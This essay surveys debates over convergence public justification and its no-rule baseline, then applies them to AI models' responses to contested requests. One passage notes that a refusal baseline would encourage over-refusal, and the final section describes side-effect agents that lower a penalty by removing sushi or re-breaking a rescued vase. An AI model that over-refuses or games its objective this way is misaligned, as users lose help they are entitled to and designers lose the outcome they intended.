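Wall raised a version of this problem in a 2013 article, "Public Reason and Moral Authoritarianism". Billingham explains it with an example in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*. Becky and Colin both hold a convergence view. Becky supports a law that requires car owners to buy and maintain an emissions-reducing device. She thinks everyone would prefer this law to none if they had adequate information. Colin thinks she has idealised people too much. He says the scientific evidence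 is disputed, and some people would still reject the law if their beliefs were only moderately corrected.

Wall argues that convergence theorists have no good way to resolve this. They could require a law to pass every version of the test that a reasonable citizen accepts, but he thinks the chance of finding such laws is "vanishingly small". This is his version of the anarchy objection. Or they could enact the law on Becky's version even though Colin rejects it. Wall calls that morally authoritarian, because convergence theorists use the same label for people who impose what they take to be moral truth on dissenters.

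Wall concludes that a principle of public justification must itself be justified to everyone. Billingham thinks this is a mistake, because Colin already accepts the principle and disagrees only about how to apply it. Billingham reports that Enoch (2013) had raised a related problem for Gaus's wider theory of social morality in *The disorder of public reason*. Enoch points out that Gaus makes moral demands based on his principle of public justification, although some people lack sufficient reason to endorse that principle, so those demands are unjustified by the principle's own standard. A convergence theorist who applies the principle only to coercive laws avoids this objection, because the principle is not a law.

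Vallier tried to answer Wall by arguing that people who reject a principle of public justification normally have other reasons to accept important laws. Billingham replies that a theorist can't say what reasons people have until she has decided how far to idealise them, which is what Becky and Colin disagree about. If Becky idealises Colin by her own standard, the idealised Colin will accept the law, so the objection has to come from the actual Colin.

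Billingham's own answer is that convergence theorists promised to respect each person's values and the reasons those values provide, not everyone's beliefs about legitimacy. If Becky has the correct test, she may support the law despite Colin's objection. He compares this with the theory that unanimous consent makes a law legitimate. A person who holds that theory can apply it to a law that everyone has consented to, even if some of them reject the theory. Billingham adds that Becky should listen carefully to Colin, because his protest is evidence that she may have misjudged his reasons.

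The answer is harder to defend when Denise joins them. She believes a moderate amount of good reasoning would make everyone a Christian, so she thinks a law enforcing Christian morality passes the test. Becky can reply only that Denise's test is wrong. Billingham accepts this and says there is a truth about which test is correct. But a fourth citizen, Andy, who wants to enforce the true morality directly, can also claim to have the correct theory of legitimacy. Billingham admits the similarity but still sees a difference, because only Becky tries to justify laws by each citizen's own values. This keeps the convergence view consistent, but its defenders can no longer claim to stand outside moral disagreement.

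Billingham discusses how much to idealise people, but his answer could also apply to the baseline. A convergence theorist could argue that if having no rule is the correct baseline, she does not have to justify it to all reasonable people. She would still need to give Arneson an argument that it is correct, and someone who favours an equality baseline could claim the same exemption.

The exemption also bears on Lister's worry that people who reasonably disagree about the default will disagree about which laws they must obey. Billingham replies that public justification may determine only when the state is permitted to coerce people, which leaves open whether they must sometimes obey laws they consider unjustified. Gaus can't easily use this reply, because he holds that a law is justified only if people have an obligation to obey it.

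## What counts as coercion, and the test of the welfare state, 2014 to 2025

Convergence theorists can keep the no-rule baseline and still try to reduce the bias towards small government by rethinking what counts as coercion. Gaus thought that a state that redistributes more also coerces more, which gives opponents of state action an advantage. That advantage would shrink if coercion were not what makes public justification necessary, or if people could suffer coercion where there is no law. Several philosophers explored these possibilities from 2014 onwards. Philosophers then debated whether a convergence view could justify a welfare state.

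### Does public justification depend on coercion?

Bird (2014), in *Coercion and public justification*, denies that coercion explains why citizens owe one another public justifications. Boettcher (2017) recounts Bird's main example in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*. A state runs a lottery that nobody has to enter and uses the proceeds to promote a contested ideal of the good life through voluntary courses, research grants and public memorials. The state forces nobody to do anything, but citizens who reject the ideal still seem to have a complaint, because the state promotes it in their name. Bird concludes that public justification is owed to citizens as co-authors of the law, whether or not the law coerces them.

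Bird agrees that coercion needs a justification, but he doesn't think it has to be a public one. If someone complains that a coercive law is unfair or won't work, officials can answer by showing that the law is sound. Public justification answers a different complaint, that the official case for a law rests on an outlook the citizen can't reconcile with her own. On this view, a libertarian's objection to a tax would no longer defeat it simply because it is coercive.

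This weakens the libertarian's veto, but it also extends public justification to policies that coerce nobody. If Bird is right, Schultz-Bergin can't exempt paid parental leave on the ground that it need not be coercive, because citizens co-author a subsidy as much as a ban.

Boettcher answers Bird with his own example, a neighbourhood association that raises money at a weekly games night and spends it on youth programmes that challenge rigid gender roles. Its reasons come from a religious creed that most residents share. Traditionalist residents resent the neighbourhood's reputation for these programmes, but few liberals would say the association owes them a public justification. Boettcher thinks the state is different because people can't easily avoid membership, no higher authority can overrule it, and its legal system is coercive. He thinks these features together explain why the state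 must publicly justify even how it spends lottery money.

Coercion therefore remains part of Boettcher's case for the requirement, but he applies the requirement to political decisions about society's basic institutions rather than to individual coercive laws. This matters for the libertarian tilt because a decision to leave wages unregulated is also a decision about basic institutions, so the requirement applies to it too. And if the legal system as a whole coerces people, as Boettcher argues, it is hard to say how much coercion any single law adds.

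### Coercion through inaction

Boettcher had already criticised the convergence view's "ambiguous presumption against coercion" in *Against the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification* (2015). The presumption applies to the state's actions, such as passing laws and issuing decrees, but not to its omissions. Boettcher contrasts this with the Marxist idea of structural coercion, which he takes from the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman. On this idea, the way a society distributes property can force people to do things, such as take a bad job, even though no individual threatens them.

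Boettcher does not accept Reiman's theory, but he needs it only to be intelligible, since a convergence view lets people object to laws on any intelligible ground. Some citizens will demand employment regulation or guaranteed health care to prevent structural coercion, and others will reject these measures as coercive. Boettcher concludes that every system of property will face a defeater from somebody, which leaves a convergence view with no justified answer to the urgent question of which system to adopt.

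Vallier defended the convergence view in a 2016 reply. In *The welfare-convergence dilemma*, a critique of his later work, Li and Wong (2025) cite the reply for the view that people should use democratic procedures to choose among the proposals in the eligible set. This helps if the Marxist and the libertarian each prefer several property systems to having none.

Voting doesn't help if a libertarian and a Marxist disagree about the baseline. The libertarian regards an unregulated labour market as the absence of a policy, while the Marxist regards it as a policy that coerces workers. When they ask whether a health care law is better than no law, they compare it with different things.

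### Discrimination as social coercion

Schultz-Bergin tries to make a similar point work in favour of the convergence view. His example is a law that requires businesses to serve customers of every race. The law threatens owners with penalties, and he notes that the American politicians Ron Paul and Rand Paul have both objected to civil rights law on such grounds. If only state coercion needs public justification, an owner might be able to defeat the law. Schultz-Bergin replies by widening the scope of public justification:

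1. People can coerce one another without the state. John Stuart Mill thought that public opinion could be more oppressive than many governments, because it leaves people fewer ways to escape.
2. Social coercion therefore needs public justification as much as state coercion does.
3. Discrimination is often coercive. Informal segregation, for example, restricts where some people may go, and other people enforce the restrictions with social penalties or violence.
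4. People who face discrimination don't have sufficient reason to accept the norms behind it, so those norms are unjustified.
5. A law against discrimination coerces some people but also removes unjustified coercion. Depending on its details, it may leave the total unchanged or reduce it.

In a hypothetical town, custom forbids cafés to serve a minority, and owners who ignore the custom can expect broken windows. A law requiring cafés to serve everyone would open them to the minority and free owners who wanted to serve these customers but were afraid to. People in the town were therefore already being coerced before the law was passed.

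Schultz-Bergin limits his claim. He doesn't think every anti-discrimination law would pass, and he accepts that a private organisation can restrict its membership without coercing anyone. He also expects some classical tilt to remain, though less than Gaus believed.

He points out that a town with no law on a subject can still have a rule on it, which people often overlook when they discuss the no-rule baseline. In the segregated town, the inhabitants enforce such a rule. Segregation therefore departs from the baseline, and the people who enforce it have to justify it. This is a good reply to Arneson's complaint that convergence theorists treat inaction as neutral, at least where an enforced custom exists.

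But rejecting the law would not return the town to the baseline, because the custom would continue. An owner who opposes the law may compare it with a town where everybody serves whomever they like and nobody breaks windows, while a member of the minority has to compare it with the town she lives in. Schultz-Bergin's argument supports the law most strongly on the minority member's comparison, but Gaus's test uses the owner's.

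The claim that the law reduces total coercion is also hard to reconcile with unanimity. Suppose a café owner dislikes segregation but believes that the state must never tell her whom to serve. She doesn't deny that her customers are her equals, so her objection may survive moderate idealisation. She doesn't have a reason to accept more coercion herself just because other people will suffer less of it.

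Schultz-Bergin could reply that the presumption in favour of liberty protects people from interference but doesn't protect their interference with others. If a neighbour padlocks Ruth's bakery, the police don't need his agreement to cut the lock. This reply is convincing when applied to people who break windows. But the owner who dislikes segregation hasn't damaged anything, so it applies to her only if refusing to serve someone coerces them.

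### How to measure coercion

Whether the café coerces anyone depends on which philosopher's definition of coercion we use. On Alan Wertheimer's account, which Boettcher discusses, one person coerces another by making a wrongful proposal that leaves her no reasonable alternative. Only threats can be coercive, because a threat would make the person worse off than some baseline and an offer would not. A proposal to serve minority customers only at the café's back door is a threat if they are already entitled to a table inside, and an offer if they are entitled to nothing. The anti-discrimination law was meant to settle whether they are entitled to a table, so the dispute about the baseline reappears as a dispute about the meaning of coercion.

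Boettcher prefers Scott Anderson's account, in which a powerful agent coerces people by using enforceable constraints to determine what they do. This definition doesn't assume that coercion is wrong. It covers the imprisonment of a violent criminal who ignored every threat, and also segregation backed by violence. A café owner may have little power of her own, but if a customer she won't serve refuses to leave, the police can remove him for trespassing. So the state uses its power against customers when it permits discrimination and against owners when it forbids discrimination.

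Bou-Habib finds the same difficulty in Gaus's treatment of property. In *Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism* he distinguishes a moralised concept of coercion, which requires that somebody's rights be violated, from a non-moralised one, which requires only that people be stopped from doing what they want. If Gaus uses the non-moralised concept, laws that protect property are coercive too, as in the example of the two houses, so he has no reason to treat laissez-faire as the less coercive starting point. Bou-Habib points out that a theorist could equally start from a property-owning democracy and require everyone to accept each step away from it, which would probably mean never leaving it.

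If Gaus uses the moralised concept, he has to know what rights people have before he can say who coerces whom. Bou-Habib contrasts property with body parts. Nearly everyone agrees that a state that redistributes kidneys violates people's rights, while one that prevents the theft of kidneys does not. There is no such agreement about large holdings of land or wealth, so Gaus can't assume that taxing them violates anyone's rights.

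Bou-Habib also argues that it matters who bears the coercion. A ban from the city's buses is a much more serious loss for someone without a car than for someone with one. He thinks that, other things equal, people should prefer an economic system that shifts coercion away from those with the fewest options, which favours a property-owning democracy. The same reasoning could support Schultz-Bergin's anti-discrimination law, since customers whom every café turns away have fewer options than the owners.

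Schultz-Bergin has a good answer to the view that having no law means having no coercion. But to show that a given law reduces coercion, he has to decide what counts as coercion and how to weigh one person's losses against another's. Reasonable people disagree about both, and these choices can determine the outcome, as the choice of baseline did.

### Vallier's case for social insurance

Welfare is a harder test for a convergence view than discrimination, because people can be poor without anyone enforcing a norm against them. Li and Wong report that Gaus was sceptical at first. In 1998 he argued that a liberal state should generally keep out of public policy, because nobody can reliably predict the effects of policies designed to promote social goals. By 2011 his argument from agency had led him to accept minimal welfare rights. Schultz-Bergin relies on the same argument, but leaves open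 whether the state must provide welfare.

Vallier goes further in *Trust in a Polarized Age* (2021). He defends a principle of social insurance, under which the state should provide income and resources to people who lack what they need to function normally as persons and citizens. This includes publicly funded health insurance, unemployment and disability benefits, pensions and food stamps. In Vallier's theory, people with different values can trust one another if they see each other following shared norms for moral reasons, and only publicly justified norms give everyone such reasons. He thinks social insurance is publicly justified, and that even libertarians have no good reason to reject it. Li and Wong find three grounds for this claim in his book and object to each.

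Vallier appeals to risk, arguing that everybody is harmed by losing food, shelter or health care, and that insurance reduces both the harm and the fear of it. Li and Wong reply that people who buy private insurance can choose how much cover they want, or go without. A compulsory scheme gives much the same cover to an entrepreneur who welcomes risk and to somebody who dreads it. Other people would accept a safety net but want recipients to work in return. Li and Wong cite the American welfare reform of 1996, which introduced work requirements and limited how many years a family could claim benefits.

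He also argues that social insurance reduces injustice, because many people are poor through circumstances they did not choose, such as the family they were born into. Li and Wong answer that people reasonably disagree about how much they owe strangers, and that some expect private charity to do more good than the state. They also question the idea that people deserve only what results from their choices. A gifted child did not choose her talent, but she can still deserve a prize in a mathematics competition.

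Vallier finally appeals to political trust, citing evidence that welfare states spread the gains of economic growth and reduce corruption, which gives citizens more reason to trust their governments. Li and Wong think the effect depends on the programme. They cite research on Brazil's Bolsa Família, one of Vallier's examples, that found a 44% error rate in reaching the intended recipients, which undermined trust. South African schemes with a similar means test had error rates of only 8–13% and increased trust. These findings are evidence against the claim that welfare always builds trust, but weaker evidence against social insurance as a principle, because they mostly concern how well governments run particular programmes.

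### The dilemma

Li and Wong conclude that moderately idealised people have no conclusive reason to endorse social insurance, and that convergence theorists face a dilemma. Convergence theorists can keep their theory and admit that the welfare state may fail its test, although Vallier has described the defence of "liberal democratic welfare-state capitalism" as one of the theory's aims. Or they can idealise people more heavily, for instance by assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and lose much of the diversity they claim to respect. Li and Wong accept that people also disagree about welfare under a consensus view. But they think consensus theorists have an easier reply, because Quong and others address their arguments to citizens who already hold egalitarian commitments.

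Some objections to Vallier are stronger than others. A person who wants benefits to depend on work may still prefer unconditional benefits to none, in which case she has no defeater. The entrepreneur does have one if he would rather have no scheme than a compulsory one. Li and Wong sometimes argue that because people can reject Vallier's reasons, his principle isn't publicly justified. This inference has the same gap as Enoch's argument from controversy, since people can reject those reasons and still prefer the principle to nothing.

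Their main argument doesn't depend on that step. They grant that people would accept many principles rather than have none, but argue that this is too weak to support Vallier's claim that a publicly justified society must have social insurance.

### Too many acceptable principles

Li and Wong describe their argument as a version of the indeterminacy objection, according to which a convergence view leaves people with too many acceptable options and no adequate way to choose among them. They illustrate it with three people who rank four principles: social insurance, Rawls's difference principle, a principle of Ronald Dworkin's that lets people's shares depend on their ambitions, and G. A. Cohen's principle of community, under which people should serve one another's needs. The table lists each person's ranking from best to worst.

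| Rank | Audrey | Bruno | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Social insurance | Rawls | Cohen |
| 2 | Dworkin | Dworkin | Rawls |
| 3 | Rawls | Social insurance | Social insurance |
| 4 | No principle | No principle | No principle |
| 5 | Cohen | Cohen | Dworkin |

Audrey and Bruno exclude Cohen's principle, and Chloe excludes Dworkin's. Social insurance and Rawls's principle are both eligible, so social insurance is permissible in this society but not required, even though nobody would prefer having no principle to having social insurance.

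The indeterminacy and anarchy objections seem opposed, but both result from comparing each proposal only with having no rule. If all three people moved having no principle up to third place in their rankings, each would accept only two principles, and no principle would be acceptable to all three. If they all ranked having no principle last, all four principles would be eligible. Convergence theorists answer the anarchy objection by stressing how bad it would be to have no rules, but the worse that would be, the more proposals are better than it.

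In this example, exactly one principle passes only if the three people differ in how much they dislike the baseline. If Audrey alone ranked having no principle above Rawls's principle, social insurance would be the only principle left, and she would get her first choice by becoming less willing to compromise.

Indeterminacy is not much of a problem for Gaus, who expected the eligible set to contain several options and left the choice to politics or social evolution, but it is more serious for Vallier. He could instead make the weaker claim that every eligible principle provides for the poor in some way. This is true of the two eligible principles in the example, but the example doesn't include a minimal safety net or a system that relies on charity. He would have to show that, for each such option, somebody ranks it below the baseline.

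### Ways of choosing one principle

Li and Wong consider several ways to get from the eligible set to social insurance. One is voting, but the result may depend on the voting system. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank social insurance first, then Rawls's principle, then Cohen's. Another 31 rank Cohen's principle first, then Rawls's, then social insurance, and the remaining 29 rank Rawls's first, then Cohen's, then social insurance. If the option with the most first choices wins, social insurance wins with 40. In a run-off between the top two, Cohen's principle beats social insurance by 60 to 40. If voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second, Rawls's principle wins with 129 points, against 91 for Cohen's and 80 for social insurance.

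Li and Wong argue that imposing any one of these systems would be arbitrary, since people have intelligible reasons to prefer different ones. Gaus had earlier answered that a procedure only has to be reasonable, not everyone's favourite. This may be enough to make the result legitimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the procedure will select social insurance.

Brian Kogelmann, a defender of the convergence view, proposed in 2017 that people could accept a principle if every major voting system would select it. If people rank three options at random, different voting systems often pick different winners. But Kogelmann found that if 10% of a population of 999 share one ranking, most systems almost always agree. The other 900 or so people give each option about 300 first choices, with totals that usually differ by a few dozen votes by chance, so the bloc of 100 decides the result.

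Li and Wong reply that the other 90% won't stay random. Parties organise voters, and a group that sees a rival bloc winning has a reason to form its own. They cite Hannu Nurmi's simulations of a society with two large, opposed blocs, in which pairs of voting systems gave different results between 15% and 59% of the time. Agreement among voting systems may therefore be temporary, whereas Vallier wants publicly justified rules to last as circumstances change.

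Social evolution could also settle the matter. In Li and Wong's story, Audrey and Bruno lead rival parties, and each hopes to form a coalition with Chloe. A traffic accident delays Bruno, so Audrey reaches Chloe first, and their coalition introduces social insurance. Bruno and Chloe both prefer Rawls's principle, which would have become law without the accident. Li and Wong conclude that such an outcome is a modus vivendi, a compromise that people keep only while the balance of power lasts. Vallier says that publicly justified rules are more than this, because people adopt them as their own and feel guilty if they break them.

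Luck in choosing a law may not have this effect. Bruno can believe he ought to pay his contributions because the scheme is in force and better than none, and still campaign to replace it. Li and Wong accept that he may have moral reasons to go along with the result, such as preserving the peace, but deny that these are conclusive. They show that he has no conclusive reason to keep social insurance when he could help introduce Rawls's principle. Gaus didn't claim that he has one, but Vallier needs something closer to that claim if social insurance is to last.

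Schultz-Bergin's restaurant example suggests another reply, that accepting a second-best option is worthwhile if it lets people coordinate. Li and Wong agree in the case of basic liberties, since religious freedom helps each person follow their own plan of life. But social insurance doesn't help Bruno live under the difference principle, and he has to accept what he regards as an injustice, a moral burden that Audrey avoids. The contrast is less sharp for property, because a society has to choose one scheme of property rights, and people who think justice favors a different scheme bear the same kind of burden. Li and Wong assume that the right to private property is widely accepted, but people who accept it still disagree about how much it covers.

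Convergence theorists could also bundle social insurance with property rights, so that anyone who rejects one loses both. Li and Wong object that Gaus and Vallier usually justify property before welfare. Vallier allows people to judge two laws together if one can't be relied on to achieve their goals without the other. Social insurance seems to meet this condition, because benefits are of little use to people who can't be sure of keeping them. But a follower of Rawls can say the same of the difference principle, and add that property rights protect what people are entitled to only if the difference principle is in force. Bundling may overcome a libertarian's veto on social insurance, but it may equally overcome a veto on the difference principle, and it doesn't help people choose between the two.

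## What "no rule" could mean for an AI system

An AI model's response to a question about something contested, such as assisted dying, depends on choices its developer has made. Several writers have argued that developers owe a justification for such choices to the people they affect. If justifying them means finding rules everyone can accept, someone has to say what the model should do when no such rules exist. The no-rule baseline is harder to describe here than it was for Sunday trading, where each shopkeeper would decide for herself, because a model has to respond in some way.

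### Proposals to justify AI to the people it affects

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that even if developers discovered the true morality, they probably couldn't persuade everybody of it. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He considers three ways of finding fair principles instead. Developers could look for principles that people already accept for their own religious or philosophical reasons. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or social position. Or they could combine people's views by a procedure such as voting.

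The first approach resembles a convergence view, and Gabriel's main candidate for it is human rights. He argues that negative rights, which forbid harming people, have wide support but cover only some situations, while positive rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have much less support. Requiring universal acceptance could therefore leave a model with a few prohibitions and no rule for most contested requests. A similar result in politics produces a minimal state, but a model could end up doing almost anything users ask or very little, depending on the default.

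Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, make public justification an explicit standard. They argue that two common aims for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give incomplete guidance and give too little weight to the need to justify a system to the people it influences. They propose using principles that result from fair processes, and expect these to form a complete set. A complete set would have a rule for every request, so it would need no default. But a process can guarantee a result only if it doesn't require everyone's acceptance, or if it specifies what happens when someone refuses.

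Contractualist proposals raise the same issue. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes as its ideal the agreement that rational people would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time, and recommends approximations that use fewer resources. The terms of any negotiated agreement depend partly on what each side gets if the talks fail, so this ideal also needs a baseline. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a later proposal by Levine and colleagues, in which a system anticipates the counterarguments of affected people. It adds that Habermas wanted discussion with the people themselves, and that simulations by current language models still fall short on contested ethical questions. Better simulations would help identify objections, but developers would still have to decide whether an objection defeats a rule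 or only counts against it.

The work on AI that comes closest to the dispute over Gaus's theory is a paper on biased algorithms. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) argue that people who call an algorithm biased are usually demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. When they have some power behind them, as in regulations, official guidelines or activism, they may make this demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise, "the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories wins out".

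Muralidharan and colleagues consider two worries that mirror the anarchy and libertarian-bias objections. Because libertarians accept any distribution that doesn't result from force or fraud, the first worry is that nobody may ever call an algorithm biased, and the second is that people may do so only in extreme cases. They answer the first with the example of an algorithm that screens for diabetic eye disease. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases. Suppose the algorithm detects only 89% in one ethnic group but 100% in everyone else. Using it on everybody would be wrong on every theory of justice they consider, including libertarianism, because a doctor who owes patients the normal standard of care would be deceiving that group. If it detects 97% in that group, strict egalitarians still object, but using it is acceptable on some reasonable theories, so nobody may publicly demand a remedy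 for bias. They answer the second worry by arguing that libertarians who see nothing wrong with racial discrimination in lending are not reasonable.

Their default is that no demand is made, which leaves an algorithm running as its owner chose. This favours companies over people who complain about them. It also doesn't settle which rules a company should give its model, because if outsiders may demand nothing, the company's own choice remains in place and still needs assessing.

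In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) raise a concern similar to the libertarian-bias objection, but from a different starting point. They worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which would be too thin to regulate an AI system, and that adding further rules would again risk imposing values on people. But nobody seems to have applied the anarchy objection itself to rules for a model's behaviour, so comparing baselines for such rules means extending the philosophers' arguments to a case they did not discuss.

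### Do a company's rules need public justification?

Convergence theorists require public justification for coercion and, in Gaus's case, for claims to moral authority as well. A company that trains its model to decline a request may be neither coercing anyone nor claiming moral authority. Steingrüber and Baum think authority is at issue only if a system issues commands or makes claims on people. A model that won't write in gender-sensitive language doesn't order the user to avoid such language. Steingrüber and Baum consider coercion the more pressing concern. The coercer would be whoever set the rules, with the model as the instrument, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by restricting her use of her bank account.

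On this account, whether a rule coerces users depends on their alternatives. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order meat. It doesn't coerce a user who can easily buy meat herself or use another assistant, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. It may coerce her if everyone has to shop through that assistant. A dominant company might therefore have to justify a rule that a small competitor could adopt freely. The small company's rule could also become coercive without changing, if its competitors closed or adopted the same rule.

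The test works less well for people who don't use the system. A man who fears that a chatbot will encourage his sick mother to end her life can't protect her by choosing a different chatbot for himself. The company doesn't coerce him by letting its model answer her. If only coercion needs public justification, users can object to a refusal but he can't object to an answer. That would favour permissive models before anyone had compared a rule with a baseline.

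There are other grounds for including him. Gabriel, writing for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, argues that norms of justice apply to AI in some uses and require it to meet a standard of public justification. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, holds that companies govern when they set rules for speech and access to information, and that fair internal procedures can't give companies the public authorisation they lack. Unlike a convergence theorist, he asks whether people actually recognise power as rightful. People might recognise or resent a rule whatever reasons an idealised citizen would have to accept or reject it.

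Boettcher's reasons for treating the state differently from a neighbourhood association apply only partly to AI companies, because people can often avoid a company's product and a legislature can overrule the company. The case for public justification is therefore strongest where a system is hard to avoid, such as when a public hospital uses it to answer patients, or when most people get their information from a few models with nearly the same rules.

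### Refusing or answering

One possible baseline is that the model refuses contested requests, or returns nothing, unless everyone accepts a rule for answering them. This favours people who object to the answers, because any one of them can keep the refusal in place. It would therefore encourage over-refusal, in which a system declines requests it could have answered without harm. People who have nobody else to ask would lose the most. Researchers have begun to measure how refusals affect users. A user who is refused learns at least that the system treats her question as unacceptable.

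Refusal can be defended as natural freedom when the developer wants to refuse, because nobody is naturally obliged to answer a stranger's questions and the user is still free to look elsewhere. But if the developer wants to answer and the user wants to read the answer, a third person whose objection requires silence is deciding what two other people may do together. This is closer to the general prohibition that one reader found in Buchanan and Tullock than to natural freedom.

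A second candidate for "no rule" is that the model answers as the user asks. The user acts on her own judgment with the model as her tool, so this baseline has a better claim to resemble natural freedom. It favours users, and companies that profit from satisfying them. Other people bear the risk that an answer helps a user hurt them, and some users may harm themselves. Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people's intentions can be misinformed, irrational or malicious, so following them is not always good even for the person who has them.

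From this baseline, the public could probably agree on some restrictions. Almost everyone would prefer a rule against helping with murder to no rule at all. But a restriction on discussing contested medical choices would fail if even one person preferred unrestricted answers. The result would be an AI version of the minimal state, with rules against plain violence and very little else. Under the refusal baseline, the same disagreement would leave the medical questions unanswered.

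A convergence theorist could argue that an AI system should answer by default because the presumption in favour of liberty protects people who ask and read. But a user's liberty to ask doesn't give her a claim to the developer's help. A customer is free to ask Ruth, the baker, for a cake she would rather not make, but she doesn't interfere with him by declining. To make answering the default for a company that would rather not answer, the theorist needs a further argument, perhaps that the company controls something people need.

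### Having no system, or keeping the old one

Comparing a rule with having no deployed system is the closest parallel to comparing laws with having no state, because without a system nobody would live under the developer's choices. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, which concerns AI in medicine, supports this kind of comparison by requiring health systems to defend a deployment's purpose and how it distributes benefits and burdens. It holds that lower costs don't by themselves justify harm to patients' autonomy or access to care. A health system that can't provide this defense has no public justification for the deployment, however well the software performs in technical tests.

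This baseline favours people who would do well without the system, including patients with good doctors and workers whose jobs it threatens. People who gain most from the system have the least power to reject a rule, because they would accept almost any version of the system rather than lose it. A person who wants no such systems could reject every version, as Shadd's Bakuninist rejects every state.

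Without the system, people would still make disputed decisions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare AI with the human decisions it replaces. Some human drivers protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians, but chance largely determines which pedestrians suffer. A fleet of self-driving cars with the same priorities would make the risk systematic. They think this makes agreement more urgent, but also that it would be irresponsible to forgo AI if it could distribute risk better, in a way that everyone affected had good reason to accept. Leaving the decisions to people therefore favours some pedestrians and passengers over others, even if nobody planned it.

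It is also unclear whether having no system respects everyone's natural freedom. If a company wants to offer a model and some people want to use it, someone would have to stop them for there to be no system, and the presumption in favour of liberty seems to require a justification for that. A convergence theorist can reply that the baseline is only a point of comparison, and that rejecting every rule doesn't authorise anyone to shut a system down. The system would then continue without publicly justified rules, which is anarchy in Enoch's sense and gives the developer little practical guidance.

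The previous model's behaviour is easier to observe. Developers can show people old and new responses side by side and change a response only if everyone prefers the new one. This status quo baseline does not resemble natural freedom. It favours whoever liked the earlier responses, and it protects the developer's first choices most of all, because there was no earlier model to compare the first one with. Like the high tax rate in Ganghof's example, a bad response could survive many versions because one person liked it.

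It also affects which objections developers hear. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which uses Rawls's idea of public reason to judge principles for AI, compares two collections of human feedback. In one, people explained why they preferred one model response to another, and mostly discussed whether it answered the question directly and correctly. In the other, before talking to any model, people described the values they wanted AI to follow, and mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. Bell and colleagues argue that people seldom mention principles a model already follows, so feedback on its responses depends heavily on how it already behaves. The two groups were doing different tasks, which could account for part of the difference. Still, a developer who only asks people to improve on the last model may not learn which of its good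 features they would insist on keeping.

### What users could find elsewhere

Developers could instead compare a response with what the user would find without the model's help. This fits Steingrüber and Baum's account of coercion, since the user's freedom to go elsewhere determines whether a refusal coerces her. It also explains why refusing to repeat a fact found in any encyclopedia seems to achieve little.

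But the alternatives differ between people. A patient with a doctor in the family loses little when a model declines to discuss her treatment, while a patient in a remote village may lose a great deal. If each person compares the rule with her own alternatives, people with good alternatives lose little by rejecting answers that others need. Developers could instead use one average set of alternatives for everyone, but then the baseline would no longer describe what most people would actually have.

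The alternatives to a model also result from rules. Abiri points out that search engines shape what people can learn about subjects such as voting and public health. Someone who switches from a model to a search engine replaces one company's choices with another's, which is different from acting without a common rule.

The comparison can become circular. Suppose only two companies offer models. The first decides that it may refuse a question because the second will answer it, and the second refuses because the first will answer. Either refusal alone would do users little harm, but together they leave users without an answer. Conversely, both companies might supply dangerous information because each considers its own answer harmless when the other already supplies it. To avoid this, the companies would need a baseline that describes both of them together, and they would again have to choose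 between answering and refusing.

### Why training leaves no unruled state

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model may continue a patient's question with an answer, more questions or an argument from an internet forum, because all of these occur in text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, using sample answers, people's ratings of its responses and sometimes written principles. If they write no rule on assisted dying, the model's responses will still depend on what it learned from examples about medicine, law and suicide.

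Removing the later training wouldn't leave a neutral model, because developers also chose the text it was trained on. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that any judgment of bias needs a baseline, and that a model's usual responses can't serve as one. A model that consistently appeals to rights, inclusion and the reduction of harm may reflect a defensible moral outlook, but he warns that calling it unbiased would turn one historical morality into the standard for judging all others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that designers of any shared AI system must let users do some things with it and not others, so each decision has winners and losers, and a society has to keep the losers engaged.

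In the segregated town, the inhabitants could at least stop enforcing the custom and let each café owner decide. But an untrained network produces only meaningless output, so removing every influence of training from a model would not reveal a judgment of its own that the developer had been suppressing.

Defenders of natural freedom can reply that they never meant freedom from influence. Parents, schools and churches shape people too, and a shopkeeper still acts on her own judgment when she decides to open on Sunday. This is a fair point about people, but to apply it to a model, they have to decide whose judgment the response expresses. A model that answers as asked mostly carries out the user's judgment, while one that declines on principle carries out the developer's. Saying that nobody has authority over anybody else does not settle whose judgment should prevail when the user wants an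 answer and the developer doesn't want the model to give one.

### A parallel in research on side effects

Engineers faced a similar choice when they tried to build agents that don't cause needless damage. An agent rewarded only for delivering a box has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way. A designer can penalize the agent for changing its surroundings, but must then choose what to compare the changed surroundings with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues examined this problem in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018). Their penalty depends on how much harder it is to reach various states of the world after the agent acts than it would be from a baseline state.

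One baseline is the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a plate of sushi to a hungry person. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi away. An inaction baseline avoids this by using the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing. In that world the person eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

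The inaction baseline creates a different problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Later versions of the work avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so the agent has no reason to undo what it has achieved.

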